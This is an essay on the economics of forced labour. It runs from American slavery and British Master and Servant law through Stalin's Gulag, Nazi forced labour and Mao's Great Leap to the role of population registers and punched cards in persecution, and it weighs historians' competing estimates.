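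These results depend on effort being hard to observe. If the employer could see how hard each person worked and dictate it, his spending on guns would no longer depend on the price of his product or on the worker's alternatives. The equations also imply that each unit of guns would save him a full unit of pay instead of a fraction, as long as there was pay left to cut. Better surveillance could therefore make coercion more profitable. *Power and progress* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) recounts that the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design, began as his brother Samuel's plan for a factory in Russia, where a few supervisors would watch as many workers as possible to get more work from them without raising wages.

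### What scarce workers do to coercion

In the model, a shortage of workers has two opposite effects on coercion. Employers produce less and their product sells for more, so workers' effort is worth more and coercion rises. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labour demand effect, and it is close to Domar's idea. But a shortage also raises wages in the free part of the economy, which gives coerced workers a better alternative if they escape and makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases overall only if the shortage raises the value of what workers produce by more than it raises what they could get elsewhere.

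A worker's alternatives also depend on what other employers do. The more likely a runaway is to end up with another employer who uses force, the less she gains by running away. Coercion by one landowner therefore makes coercion easier for his neighbours, while a town that takes in runaways makes it harder for all of them.

This can explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but grew harsher in much of eastern Europe when the population there fell later. Western peasants could leave for the towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers wanted its grain, so labour became more valuable while workers gained few new ways to leave. The explanation is plausible, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer it as an interpretation and do not measure either effect.

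Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested the relationship between land per worker and coercion in 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Since all the villages belonged to one serf society, differences in law and politics were less likely to distort the comparison. On balance, more land per worker was associated with more coercion, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. These results support Domar for places where serfdom already existed, but they cannot show that scarce labour creates serfdom where peasants are free.

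### Cotton mills and American slavery

The growth of cotton slavery in the United States is the clearest case of industry making forced labour more profitable. In the 1780s, British mill owners wanted far more cotton than the world was growing. The variety that grew well across the inland South had sticky seeds, and one person needed about a day to clean a pound by hand. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, separated the fibre from the seeds and could clean about fifty pounds a day. The gin did not speed up planting, weeding or picking, so growing more cotton required many more people in the fields.

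The American cotton crop grew from about 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to about 2 billion in 1860, and by the late 1850s Britain bought more than three-quarters of its raw cotton from the United States. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million over the same period. As Acemoglu and Johnson note, the cotton gin made the country the world's largest cotton exporter and made slavery more savage.

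In the model's terms, the gin and the mills raised the value of field work, while the law kept coercion easy and escape difficult. Slave patrols hunted runaways, and from 1850 a federal law required officials in the free states to help return them. Slaveholders and traders moved about a million people from the older states to the new cotton lands. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a market in slaves tends to make enslaved people worse off, because it moves them to the most productive employers, who gain the most from using force.

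Some planters' complaints that slavery hardly paid are weak evidence that it was unprofitable. Domar points out that in a working slave market, the price of a person rises until it includes the profit expected from their labour. A new buyer then earns little more than ordinary interest, while existing slaveholders become richer. In New Orleans, the price of a young man for field work rose from roughly $500 in 1800 to about $1,800 in 1860. Buyers would not have paid so much if they had expected to lose money.

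It is harder to tell how much of the growth in output came from force. The average worker picked about four times as much cotton per day in 1862 as in 1801. Edward Baptist, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), attributed this increase to whippings tied to rising quotas. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attributed most of it to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. Because the plants changed so much, the increase doesn't show how much harder people worked.

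The behaviour of freed people is better evidence. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that hours worked per head of the rural black population fell by 28 to 37 per cent after emancipation. Freed people also resisted working in gangs. Both findings fit the prediction that coercion extracts more effort than workers would choose to sell.

Industry made slavery more profitable but did not require it. British mills still got their cotton after abolition. By about 1880 the South was growing more cotton than in 1860, mostly with sharecroppers, who farmed a landlord's fields for part of the crop. Many sharecroppers were in debt to their landlord and faced violence if they tried to leave, so they were not wholly free.

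### Prosecuting workers who left

Employers in Britain's own factories and mines also used force, though in a much milder form. Under Master and Servant law, a worker who broke a contract by leaving early committed a crime, while an employer who broke one could normally only be sued for money. An Act of 1823 allowed magistrates to imprison such workers for up to three months. The rules went back to medieval laws written mainly for farm workers. According to the web appendix to Naidu and Yuchtman's study of the law, industrial growth left it unclear whether those rules covered the new trades, and a series of Acts then extended criminal penalties to them.

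Courts in England and Wales heard about 10,000 of these cases a year between 1858 and 1875. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, examined whether prosecutions followed the demand for labour. They identified booms in textiles, iron and coal from changes in the prices of industrial goods, which individual employers could not control. Booms in all three industries increased prosecutions, probably because workers could earn more elsewhere just when their employers most wanted to keep them. Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, after unions had campaigned against them. Wages then rose faster in the counties where more workers had been prosecuted, which suggests that the threat of prison had held wages down.

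Economists later reproduced the published results and confirmed them in many further tests. The results were less robust when the analysis included other kinds of prosecution or allowed for different year-to-year changes in each region. Booms may have coincided with busier courts or with regional changes that had little to do with labour contracts.

The findings also fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model imperfectly. In that model, the threat of force keeps the worker in her job, so nobody needs to prosecute her. Naidu and Yuchtman needed a different model, in which some workers break their contracts. Prosecutions show how often employers carried out the threat, so a county where every worker was too frightened to leave would have had none.

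Even so, the case considerably weakens the belief that industrial employers naturally prefer free labour. Factory owners in the most advanced economy of the time used criminal law to keep workers for as long as Parliament allowed, and they used it most when business was good.

### Careful work and the end of serfdom in Prussia

Force is better at making people work hard than at making them work carefully. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that frightened workers may dig or row harder but are bad at delicate tasks, and that resentful ones can ruin valuable equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach a similar conclusion without relying on psychology. When a coerced worker becomes more useful to her present employer, he has more reason to coerce her. She therefore has little reason to learn to use his particular machines and may even gain by sabotaging them, though she has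 good reason to learn skills that would help her elsewhere.

If industry needs skill and care, factory owners might want to end serfdom. Quamrul Ashraf, Francesco Cinnirella and colleagues argued this about Prussia in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (2017). An edict of October 1807 ended personal serfdom there by 1810, but many peasants still owed their lords labour and other dues. An ordinance of 1821 let them buy out these dues for 25 times their yearly value. Some counties settled these claims much faster than others.

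Ashraf and his co-authors used the number of water mills in 1819 as a proxy for how much early industrial capital the local elite owned. Counties with more mills later freed peasants from their obligations faster. The researchers infer that owners of mills and machines gave up some control over labour because willing workers made their capital more productive.

This is only suggestive. Counties with many mills may simply have been richer, with peasants who could better afford to buy themselves out. Industry also can't explain the edict itself, because Prussia had few factories when its government, desperate for reform, issued it after Napoleon had beaten the Prussian army in 1806. Landowners also did well from the change. Under rules of 1811, many peasants had to give up a third or half of their land to get clear title to the rest, and those left with too little went to work on the estates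 for wages. As Domar would expect, landowners no longer needed serfs once enough people had no land of their own.

Work that requires skill and care weakens the case for coercion, but it does not rule out slavery. In the 1840s the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond, Virginia, trained enslaved men to puddle iron, a difficult job in which a mistake could spoil a whole batch. Some Southern ironmasters paid enslaved workers for anything they made beyond a set quota. Force alone was less effective for skilled work, so owners kept the coercion and added payment, much as the employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model rewards success.

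### When employers choose force

Forced labour is most profitable in heavy, repetitive work with results that are easy to count, when the product is in demand and workers have nowhere else to go. Cotton picking met all these conditions. Paying wages works better when the work needs care, when workers handle expensive equipment or when other employers compete for them. A labour shortage makes workers more valuable to those who control them, but it also gives them better places to run to. Its effect on forced labour therefore depends largely on whether the law helps workers leave or sends them back.

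The effect of a new machine depends on which task it takes over. The cotton gin replaced the people who cleaned cotton and so raised the demand for people to pick it, whereas the mechanical harvester put pickers out of work. *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020) reports that machines harvested 42 per cent of cotton in the American South in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade. It argues that landowners who no longer need many workers lose their economic reason to support authoritarian rule. Across countries, farm mechanisation tends to go with more democracy, though the link is weaker in some tests that account for worldwide changes over time.

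Acemoglu and Wolitzky had private employers in mind, and a dictator differs from such employers in ways that mostly make forced labour more attractive. He can close the borders, control every large employer and make leaving a job a crime, so that runaways have no one else to work for. He may also want steel or weapons at almost any cost, as Stalin and Hitler did when they filled camps and factories with prisoners and deportees. A private owner would stop using force once it lost him money, but a government can cover the loss from taxes.

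However, forced labour can be profitable without a dictatorship. Slavery grew in the United States under elected governments, although enslaved people could not vote, and Britain's Parliament made leaving a job a crime. Industry gave some employers strong reasons to use force, and both countries allowed it while still holding elections.

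## Forced labour and mass mobilisation under Stalin, Hitler and Mao

Stalin, Hitler and Mao each forced millions of people to work, but their economies were at very different stages of development. Germany had been a leading industrial power since before 1914. The Soviet Union was building most of its heavy industry while it coerced its workers, and China had very little heavy industry in 1958. If mass forced labour depends on industrial technology, Mao should have found it much harder to organise than Hitler did.

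### Grain from the collective farms

Late in 1929 Stalin began forcing the Soviet Union's roughly 25 million peasant households to give up their land and animals to collective farms. He wanted grain to feed the new industrial towns and to pay for foreign machinery, and he did not want to pay the price peasants asked for it. Each farm had to deliver a quota to the state at a low fixed price. Its members divided what was left according to the number of "labour days" each had worked, and after a poor harvest there could be almost nothing to divide. By 1937 more than nine in ten households belonged to collective farms. Members kept small private plots, so they were not simply forced labourers, but most could not legally move to a town without permission.

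Party activists and police enforced the policy village by village. In 1930 and 1931 they deported about 1.8 million people labelled "kulaks", or rich peasants, to settlements in the Urals, Siberia, Kazakhstan and the far north. Most travelled in goods trains. On arrival, the deportees had to cut timber, mine or build. Several hundred thousand died there, many of them children.

The Soviet state collected about 11 million tonnes of grain in 1928 and about 23 million in 1931, from a harvest that was probably no larger. Peasants slaughtered animals rather than hand them over, and many more starved, so the number of horses fell by about half between 1929 and 1933. *The Years of Hunger* (2004), by R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, estimates that 5.5 to 6.5 million people died in the famine that followed. Other estimates range from about 5 to 8 million.

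Machines did little to bring about collectivisation. Soviet farms had few tractors in 1930, and new ones took years to make up for the lost horses. The men who seized the grain searched barns and carted the sacks to the nearest station. Railways mattered after that, because they took the grain to towns and ports.

Soviet factory workers could still change jobs fairly easily in the 1930s. A decree of June 1940 made it a crime to quit without permission or to miss work, and arriving more than twenty minutes late counted as missing work. Soviet courts convicted about 2 million people under the decree in the second half of 1940. By comparison, courts in England and Wales had heard about 10,000 cases a year under Master and Servant law. Most of those convicted in the Soviet Union kept their jobs and lost part of their pay, but people who had quit usually went to prison for a few months.

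### What the Gulag built

The Gulag, short for Main Administration of Camps, was the branch of the Soviet political police that ran most of the country's prison labour. Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, traces the system to a Politburo resolution of June 1929, which ordered new camps for up to 50,000 prisoners to develop the natural resources of remote regions. By January 1930 the arrests accompanying collectivisation had brought in almost 180,000, and the police had to find work for them.

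Soviet camps and labour colonies held 1.9 million people at the start of 1941 and 2.5 million in the early 1950s. Gregory gives these figures in *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*, the opening chapter of a collection he edited with Valery Lazarev from newly opened archives. About 18 million people passed through the camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953. Trains carried most prisoners, and ships took others on to the Kolyma goldfields in the far north-east, which had no railway. Prisoners dug canals, laid track, felled timber, mined nickel at Norilsk, inside the Arctic Circle, and produced nearly all the country's gold. Kolyma yielded less than 2 tonnes of gold between 1928 and 1933, but 51.5 tonnes in 1937.

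Prisoners made up a much smaller share of Soviet workers outside farming than the roughly 23 per cent that one researcher had estimated before the archives opened. Khlevnyuk calculates that about 2 million prisoners and exiles worked in industry, construction and transport in 1950, or 7 per cent of the labour in those sectors. Gregory puts Gulag labour at 2 per cent of the whole labour force, including farms, but at about one in five construction workers.

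Camp and colony records list about 1.6 million deaths between 1930 and the mid-1950s, roughly a million of them between 1941 and 1945. The real number is higher, because camps often released prisoners who were about to die. Golfo Alexopoulos, in *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2017), argues that at least 6 million people died because of their imprisonment. Many specialists think her estimate is far too high.

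Gregory's evidence suggests that the police did not arrest people because the economy needed workers. The Gulag's planners kept expecting fewer prisoners, and even the five-year plan drawn up during the mass arrests of 1937 and 1938 projected a fall. Khlevnyuk adds that many of the people shot in those years were healthy men with skills that the camps badly lacked. A police force that mainly wanted labour would have kept them alive. Once the prisoners were in the camps, however, Stalin and his ministers did see them as an economic opportunity.

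Some historians have called the Gulag necessary for rapid industrialisation. Free workers would have wanted high pay to live in the Arctic, whereas the police could send prisoners anywhere and move them when a project ended. Khlevnyuk replies that many of the projects were not worth building. About 140,000 prisoners worked on the canal between the White Sea and the Baltic, which took two years to build but ran at 44 per cent of capacity in 1940 and 20 per cent in 1950. By 1938 the government had stopped work on 5,000 kilometres of railway, much of it built by prisoners. That was more than the whole network gained between 1933 and 1939. Khlevnyuk did not have a full account of the waste, but his examples include some of the Gulag's largest projects. He thinks officials approved such schemes partly because prisoners seemed to cost so little.

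### Why the camps shrank after 1953

The prisoners' low productivity had worried camp managers for years. Until 1939 a prisoner could shorten his sentence by working well. Lavrenty Beria, the new head of the political police, abolished this reward, which had let the best workers leave early, but in doing so he removed the managers' most effective incentive. Managers could still cut the rations of prisoners who missed their quotas, but hungry prisoners soon became too weak to meet any quota. Prisoners and their bosses both exaggerated output, a practice so common that it had its own name, *tufta*.

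After the war the camps again shortened sentences for good work, and from 1950 most of them paid wages. Khlevnyuk compares this to turning slaves into serfs. Even so, more than a quarter of prisoners on piecework missed their targets in 1951 and 1952. Supervision was also getting more expensive. Gregory reports that the number of guards rose from 107,000 in 1941 to 257,000 in 1953, while the number of inmates grew by only about a third. Many of the guards, however, were prisoners themselves.

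Machines made the Gulag's labour less useful. The police had 158 excavators on their building sites at the start of 1940 and 955 at the end of 1952, and the share of earth-moving done by machine rose from 52 per cent in 1946 to 88 per cent in 1952. The sites now needed people who could operate expensive equipment, and in 1951 the interior minister asked Beria to free 6,000 prisoners so that they could work as employees on two hydroelectric dams. This fits the economic theory that force works best in heavy, repetitive jobs. Conversely, Khlevnyuk finds that ministries with access to prisoners had less reason to mechanise.

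When Stalin died in March 1953, the interior ministry was responsible for construction projects with an estimated total cost of 105 billion roubles, but it had only 13 billion to spend that year. Within weeks Beria cancelled projects worth 49 billion, and the government released about a million of the 2.5 million prisoners. Revolts in the camps gave it another reason to act. Nearly all these problems had existed while Stalin was alive, and the economic case for closing camps had been strong for years, but his government had kept expanding the system and no one could act on that case until he died.

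### Did Soviet growth require coercion?

Soviet output grew very fast during this period. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, report that income per head rose by 80 per cent between 1928 and 1940, while agriculture's share of the labour force fell from 74 to 54 per cent. In 1940 the country made 4.5 times as much pig iron and 20 times as many machine tools as in 1928. Economists disagree about whether a less brutal government could have done as well.

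Robert Allen, an economic historian, built a simulation of the Soviet economy for *Farm to Factory* (2003) and reran the 1930s with some of Stalin's policies removed. He concentrated on three:

1. The government put much of its investment into steel and machinery instead of consumer goods.
2. It set factories output targets and covered their losses with credit, so they hired people whom a profit-seeking firm would have turned away.
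3. It collectivised the farms.

When Allen kept the first two policies but let peasants go on farming for themselves and selling their grain, industry grew almost as fast. Collectivisation sped up growth slightly, mainly by driving people into the towns, but it badly damaged farming. Allen concluded that planned industrialisation succeeded and did not require the famine. He also doubted that Russia would have done as well under the tsars, because its growth before 1914 had relied on high grain prices and railway building, neither of which could last.

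Cheremukhin and his co-authors reached a different conclusion about the tsarist economy. They used a growth model with two sectors, farming and everything else, to measure how far the actual economy departed from one in which workers, capital and goods moved freely, both in 1885 to 1913 and in 1928 to 1940. They then projected the tsarist period's productivity trends and obstacles to movement forward and compared the result with what happened under Stalin.

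"Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?", a 2013 working paper, estimates that Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940. If the pattern of the late 1930s had continued, people living after 1940 would have gained about 16 per cent, because more of the workforce was now in industry. For someone born in 1928, the net loss was about 1 per cent, excluding the harm from famine and terror. Stalin's record looked worse when compared with Japan, which had been at a similar stage before the First World War.

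These figures depend heavily on how Russia would have developed without a revolution, which nobody can observe. The model also leaves out the war. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the paper, calls the heavy industry at Magnitogorsk "a priceless asset for the world" in the Second World War, because it lay far beyond the reach of the German army. Since deported peasants helped to build the city, this is one of the better arguments that forced labour served a purpose. But it shows only that steelworks in the Urals were valuable, not that building them required forced labour.

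The comment also credits Stalin with breaking up industrial monopolies and removing the barriers that kept peasants in their villages. The 2017 published version of the paper gives some support to the first claim but not the second, because it found no evidence that tsarist farm institutions had seriously held back the move into industry.

Allen judges Soviet planning much more favourably than Cheremukhin and his colleagues do, but neither side finds that collectivisation, the policy that coerced the most people, was a major source of growth.

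### Foreign workers in Nazi Germany

Hitler's government had a far greater need for forced labour because it sent millions of German workers to the front. It had not planned to bring in foreigners on a large scale. Herbert explains in *Forced Laborers in the Third Reich* that Nazi leaders thought foreigners endangered the purity of German blood, but feared unrest if they drafted German women instead. They chose the foreigners and imposed harsh rules to limit their contact with Germans. Polish workers had to wear a badge, and a Polish man who slept with a German woman faced public execution.

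In the summer of 1944, 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany. The largest groups were Soviet citizens (about 2.8 million), Poles (1.7 million) and French people (1.3 million). More than half of the Polish and Soviet civilians were women, and their average age was under twenty. Foreigners made up 26.5 per cent of all workers, 46 per cent of those in farming and about half of those in armaments. The National WWII Museum's *Nazi Forced Labor Policy in Eastern Europe* puts the overall share at one-fifth, perhaps because it uses a broader count of the labour force.

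More people than this worked in Germany over the whole war, because some died, escaped or went home. Herbert estimates 9.5 to 10 million civilians and prisoners of war. Spoerer's *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (2010) estimates 13.5 million, including concentration camp prisoners, and considers at most a fifth of them volunteers. nsdoku's *Forced laborers* gives a total of about 25 million because it also counts people who had to work for the Germans in occupied countries.

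The Germans first tried to recruit volunteers. In rural areas of allied countries they sent drummers to attract a crowd after church. When too few people signed up in occupied countries, the Germans closed local businesses and cut the rations of families whose members had not registered for work. They also made local governments call up whole age groups, and more than 600,000 French workers went to Germany in this way. In Poland and the Soviet Union, German forces surrounded villages, cinemas and churches and took whoever could not prove they had a job. Between April and December 1942 they brought 1.3 million Soviet civilians to Germany, mostly in closed goods wagons.

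Herbert believes that German farming and industry would have collapsed in 1942 at the latest without foreign workers. This is hard to prove, since the government might have cut civilian production further or drafted more women, but his view is understandable given that a quarter of the workforce was foreign by 1944. The Gulag was never nearly as important to the Soviet economy. Forced labour thus mattered more in the richer and more industrial country, mainly because of the war.

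### Hunger, output and extermination

These workers' output depended largely on whether they had enough to eat. Soviet miners in Germany were so badly fed that by the end of 1942 one in six was unfit for work, and the rest produced on average 37 per cent as much as German miners. After Germany's defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, the authorities linked rations to output and trained more of the workers. Their performance improved greatly, and some employers' reports from 1944 rated Soviet men at 80 per cent or more of the German level.

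Concentration camps were much less productive. A private rifle manufacturer needed only 17 per cent of the workers that the Buchenwald workshop used for the same output. The SS, which ran the camps, therefore did better by hiring prisoners out to companies. Companies paid 4 or 6 marks a day for each prisoner, about half what a German worker cost. Most of the money went to the finance ministry, and Spoerer thinks the SS gained mainly in power, because it controlled the last reserve of labour.

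The chemical company I.G. Farben used about 35,000 prisoners at Monowitz, its plant beside Auschwitz, and between 23,000 and 30,000 of them died. It had agreed with the SS that no more than 5 per cent of the prisoners could be off sick, so the SS sent ill prisoners back to Auschwitz and replaced them. The company also tried rewarding hard work with camp money, but this failed because prisoners could not buy food with it. Prisoners on production lines were more likely to survive than those on building sites, because their replacements took weeks to train. Spoerer's rule of thumb is that the more skill a job required, the more likely the prisoner was to survive.

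The regime also killed millions of people whose work it could have used. The Germans captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers. By Herbert's count, 3.5 million of them died, though other historians usually give about 3 million or a little more. More than half of the 3.3 million captured in 1941 died of hunger, cold or exhaustion, or were killed. Late that year, under pressure from industry, the government decided to use Soviet prisoners as workers, but by March 1942 only 160,000 had gone to work in Germany.

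Nazi leaders treated Jewish workers as expendable even when arms factories wanted them. The police took Jews from their workplaces in Berlin in February 1943 and deported them to Auschwitz, after making sure foreigners could fill their jobs. That autumn the SS shot 17,000 Jewish workers from its own factories near Lublin, just as output there was rising. In 1944 the labour shortage became so severe that Hitler let Jewish prisoners work in Germany again. About 458,000 Hungarian Jews arrived at Auschwitz that year. The SS picked out 108,000 for work and gassed about 350,000.

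Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), argues that food partly connected these two policies. German leaders wanted foreign workers but did not want to feed everyone under their control. They starved or murdered people they considered useless or dangerous, which left more food for Germans and for the workers they valued. This explains some of the timing, especially in Poland in 1942, but not why they killed trained workers they were already feeding. In those cases racial ideology overrode the needs of the economy.

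Estimates of the death toll depend on which victims they include. Spoerer and Jochen Fleischhacker concluded in 2002 that roughly 2.5 million of the 13.5 million people who worked in Germany did not survive the war. That figure excludes the Jews whom the SS killed on arrival at the extermination camps and most of the Soviet prisoners who starved in the east.

### The Great Leap Forward

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to overtake the industrial countries by putting China's rural population to work. China had begun to build modern factories with Soviet help, but it was still very poor. In 1957 it made about 8 kilograms of steel per person, compared with about 28 in the Soviet Union in 1928. It had about 15,000 tractors for more than half a billion rural people.

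Mao mobilised more people than Stalin or Hitler. The party merged almost all peasant households into about 26,000 "people's communes" within months. According to official reports, as many as 100 million people dug canals and reservoirs in the winter of 1957 to 1958, and about 90 million joined the drive to make steel the following autumn. Those numbers are probably inflated, but the number of workers in farming did fall by almost 40 million in 1958, from about 190 million.

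Most people worked within walking distance of home, and local party officials did not need trains or camps to control them. The communes replaced family cooking with canteens, which let officials withhold food from anyone who refused to work. Beatings were common. Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), estimates that torture and summary killings alone killed at least 2.5 million people.

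Much of the work was useless. Villagers melted down pots and tools in small clay furnaces, and the government later admitted that about 3 million of the 11 million tonnes of steel it had claimed for 1958 were unfit for industrial use. Some of the reservoirs and canals helped farmers in later decades, but others soon failed. Meanwhile, crops rotted because too few people were available to harvest them. Grain output fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to about 144 million in 1960.

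Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), used provincial data to estimate the causes of this fall. They attributed about a third of it to the transfer of workers and other resources out of farming, and more than a quarter to the state taking so much grain that farmers were too hungry to work properly. Bad weather played a smaller part.

Between 15 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine, with many estimates around 30 million. The range is wide because officials failed to record many deaths and historians disagree about how many people would have died in normal years. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that the country still produced enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation. During the famine, death rates were higher in rural areas that produced more grain per person. Officials had set each area's grain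 quota according to its expected harvest, so when harvests fell everywhere, they took too much from the areas where they had expected the most grain.

Politics prevented the government from using even what it knew, although better statistics would have helped. Local officials reported impossibly large harvests because modest figures could end their careers. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began purging people who agreed with Peng. The worst year of the famine came afterwards. In 1961 the government began importing grain and sending millions of people back from the towns to the fields, and deaths fell.

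The Great Leap shows that a ruler can mobilise a vast workforce without an industrial economy. It is an imperfect test, because trains carried grain out of hungry provinces and leaders used telephones to press for higher output. But most of the digging and smelting relied on hand tools, and the people in charge were usually close enough to watch the workers. China lacked the equipment and skill to turn this labour into good steel.

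### What industry made possible

Railways mattered more than any other technology to forced labour in the Soviet Union and Germany. During the deportations of 1942, Germany brought in an average of more than 140,000 Soviet civilians a month, while Atlantic slave traders at their busiest usually carried fewer than that in a year. No earlier ruler could have taken people from their homes and put them to work a thousand kilometres away so quickly. Railways mattered much less in China and on Soviet collective farms, where people worked near home.

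Heavy industry did more to create a demand for forced labour than to make it possible. Stalin needed grain because he was building factories, and Hitler needed foreign workers because Germany had to produce tanks and aircraft while its own men were fighting. Mao's attempt to catch up with industrial countries created a similar demand, even though China had few factories.

Officials in all three regimes were much better at taking labour and food from people than at giving rulers the information they needed. Local labour offices in Nazi Germany could supply a factory with Ukrainian workers, and Chinese officials could collect a third of the harvest. But the threat of punishment that made people obey orders also gave them a reason to lie. Prisoners and camp bosses in the Gulag falsified output figures, and Chinese officials falsified harvest figures.

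Germany's own history is the best evidence that technology cannot explain the worst of this. Spoerer notes that Germany had put about 2.5 million prisoners of war and almost half a million foreign civilians to work in the First World War. It already had a dense railway network and an efficient bureaucracy. The army deported about 60,000 Belgians in the winter of 1916 to 1917, but stopped after protests at home and abroad. About 5 per cent of Russian soldiers in German captivity died in that war, compared with about 60 per cent of Soviet prisoners in the Second World War. A general shortage of food cannot explain the difference, because German civilians went hungrier in the first war than in most of the second. By 1941 Germany's rulers regarded Slavs as inferior and had planned to let millions of them starve, and no parliament or free press could object.

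In the Soviet Union and China, ruling parties did much of the organising that machines could not do. The Chinese party had about 12 million members in 1958 and officials in nearly every village. These officials could assign work, control food and report neighbours who complained, on a scale earlier Chinese governments could not match. The Soviet party was much weaker in the countryside in 1929 and had to send in workers and police from the towns. This difference helps explain why Mao, with far less industry, could organise the peasants faster than Stalin had.

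## Registering and watching a population

In a Chinese village in 1958, party officials could watch their neighbours without keeping many records, because they already knew everyone. Officials in a city of strangers have more to do. To deal with one particular person, they must:

1. identify him, so that they do not confuse him with somebody else;
2. record facts about him, such as his address, religion or opinions;
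3. find the record again when they want it;
4. act on it, for instance by sending police to the address.

Industrial technology sped up some of these steps much more than others.

| System | Identify | Record | Retrieve | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census with punched cards | An official lists the members of each household | Clerks punch the answers into cards | A machine sorts and counts the cards | Planners use the totals; police who want names usually have to go back to the paper forms |
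| Dutch population register, a card index | Each resident has a card at the town hall and, from 1941, an identity card with a photograph and fingerprint | Clerks note addresses, marriages and religion | A clerk looks up the name | Police get a list of addresses |
| Soviet internal passport | Police issue a booklet with the holder's name, date of birth and ethnic group | Police register each address | Police and employers ask to see the booklet | Police expel or arrest people who lack the right stamp |
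| East Germany's Stasi files | Officers register a person by name and date of birth | Informers and telephone taps supply reports | Clerks trace a name to a file through two separate card indexes | Officers arrest people, block their careers or spread rumours about them |

### Counting people and finding them

The American engineer Herman Hollerith built his punched-card machines for the United States census of 1890. A clerk punched a hole in a card for each answer. Pins then passed through the holes and closed electrical circuits, which advanced counters. According to the Library of Congress (2021), officials needed eight years to tabulate the 1880 census, but only two and a half with the machines. Officials could also re-sort the cards to answer a new question, such as how many carpenters had been born abroad.

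This greatly improved the retrieval of totals, but a total rarely helps anyone make an arrest. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) sorts population data by how closely it identifies individuals. Figures for a province or a large city are useful for policy and propaganda. Soldiers can use figures for a single village or city block to choose where to surround and search. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of this kind for Japanese Americans, which helped it plan their removal to camps. Records with names and addresses are the most dangerous, and a government can keep them with very simple equipment. From 1884, the authorities on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona required each Native American man to wear a brass tag. Its shape stood for his tribe, a letter for his band and a number for him, and a book listed the names.

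### The Soviet internal passport

The Bolsheviks abolished the internal passports that tsarist governments had used since the eighteenth century. Stalin's government brought them back on 27 December 1932, while collectivisation was driving hungry peasants into the towns. Gregory writes in *Lenin's Brain* that people now needed a passport to live in the most important cities and industrial centres. Anyone who did not qualify had to leave quickly or face arrest. Within days the political police ordered lists of "anti-Soviet elements" to be removed, and about 400,000 people fled the cities in the first half of 1933.

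The passport was a paper booklet, and it worked because people had to keep showing it. It went with a registration of address, the *propiska*, and nobody could get a job without one, according to a review of Albert Baiburin's *The Soviet Passport* on the history site H-Soz-Kult. Employers therefore checked documents for the police, who did not need to search a central file for every illegal resident. Most collective farmers got no passport, and in early 1933 police stopped peasants fleeing the famine in Ukraine and the North Caucasus. By mid-March they had caught about 220,000 and sent most of them home, where many starved.

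Moine suggests in *Passportization, migration statistics and social identity controls* that planning and counting migration became less important to the passport system than checking individuals' identities. Alexopoulos reports in *Passport System* that police also used passports to purge Poles, Germans and Finns from the western borderlands, but she adds that the system was erratic at first. Many people forged passports or lived in towns without a valid one, and factory managers desperate for workers had little reason to check closely.

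### Were punched cards decisive for the Holocaust?

In *IBM and the Holocaust*, the American journalist Edwin Black makes the best-known case for the importance of machines. He claims that Hollerith technology let Hitler "automate his persecution of the Jews", from identifying them to deporting and killing them, and thinks this explains how the Nazis found Jews so quickly and accurately. According to the statistics magazine Significance, IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, won the contract for the German census of 1933. Germany's allies used the machines too. The Forward's *Then They Came for the Gypsies* describes Romanian census cards that recorded each person's ethnic group, occupation and address, and machines that sorted 24,000 cards an hour.

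Historians mostly object to the step from counting Jews to finding them. *Locating the victims* (Kistermann, 1997) disputed that the authorities used the German census results in this way four years before Black's book appeared. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* also rejects the claim. Germans and their helpers worked from the membership lists of Jewish communities, church and tax records, and police registers. They also ordered Jews to register themselves and relied on neighbours to point out those who did not. Officials in Berlin could use the machines to find out how many Jews lived in a given city, but about 4.5 million of the 6 million victims lived in Poland, the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union, where the occupiers lacked even these counts.

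In Lithuania, where there were no punched cards, the Germans and local collaborators killed more than nine in ten Jews, which is strong evidence against Black's claim that the cards were decisive. The SS introduced Hollerith machines at the headquarters of the concentration camps in 1942, but used them to keep track of living prisoners, for example to find out which camps had tailors. The machines therefore helped the SS more with forced labour than with finding victims.

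The evidence that paper registers mattered is much stronger. In the 1930s a Dutch official, Jacobus Lentz, helped to build a population register meant to follow everyone from birth to death. DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0* credits him with adding a personal index card for each resident. After the German invasion he quickly adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

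These countries differed in other ways. The Netherlands had a Nazi civilian government and few places to hide, whereas German troops did not occupy southern France until November 1942. A comparison within the Netherlands is more informative. Seltzer and Anderson report that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many of the refugees had avoided registering. The refugees may also have been warier because they had already fled the Nazis once. The Dutch resistance believed the cards mattered enough to set fire to Amsterdam's population registry in March 1943, but the fire destroyed only about 15 per cent of the records.

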